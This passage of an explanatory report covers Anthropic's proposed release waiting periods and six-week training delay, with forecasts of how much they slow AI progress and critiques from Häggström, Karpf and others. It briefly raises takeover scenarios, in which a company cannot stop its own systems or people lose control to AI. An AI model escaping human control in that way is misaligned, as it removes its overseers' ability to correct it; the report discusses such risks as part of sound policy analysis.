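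This would slow the loop that Eth and Davidson describe, with the greatest effect when the loop was running fastest. If a company produced a better model every four months and each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait would make the cycle 50% longer. If it produced one every month, the wait would triple the cycle's length. However good the AI became, the company could complete only about six cycles a year.

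Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei says Anthropic may extend the wait later.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had used the time to strengthen security and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

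### Is it enough?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, think the training delay will achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research during the six weeks, so it can train a model in January using whatever it has learned since November.

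The waiting periods do better. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also calculates the effect of waiting periods, using the AI Futures Project's model. Its results are therefore not independent of Lifland's, which he stresses are very uncertain.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
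| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | AI research fully automated about 2 months later, nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

The delays are this short because a company can keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, so a law that covered only major new models would probably achieve less.

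Even 126 days is short for most institutions. Kingsland's council could pass an ordinance in that time, but the European Union took about eight months just to postpone some of its AI rules. The extra time could still be valuable if it came during a jump. If AI capability doubled every month, a four-month delay would leave officials facing AI a sixteenth as capable as it would otherwise have been on the same date.

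In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that Anthropic will be unable to stop its own systems after six more generations of AI, so six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. He also assumes that no progress happens during each wait, which favors Anthropic. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half as long as his 84.

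Lifland would also go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years. Still, he welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to companies setting the pace at all. Writing after the September essay, he accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Without such backing, he expected evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the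 accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He added that evaluators earning a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there.

METR's work at Anthropic partly supports Karpf. The evaluators published a finding that attracted wide attention, but Anthropic decided what to redact. Amodei answers some of the criticism in his November essay, where he now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to let the government block even models that a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But until such a law passes, Anthropic decides how long to wait.

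### The costs of slowing down

Delay can also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a four-month delay would mean about 200,000 more deaths.

By the same reckoning, if AI killed everyone, about eight billion people would die, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 40,000. That seems a small reduction, but the delay wouldn't achieve it if researchers wasted the time. The comparison also doesn't work if people lose control to AI but everyone survives, because people disagree about how much governing themselves is worth.

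A country that slowed down alone might also lose its lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead over China is much too short for the slowdown he wants, but he concludes that the two countries need an agreement. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

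Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem with any limit on AI's influence. If only some countries accept one, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. They add that the more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. A company that stood to lose its lead through a 60-day wait would have a strong incentive to argue that its new model wasn't "significantly" more capable than the last.
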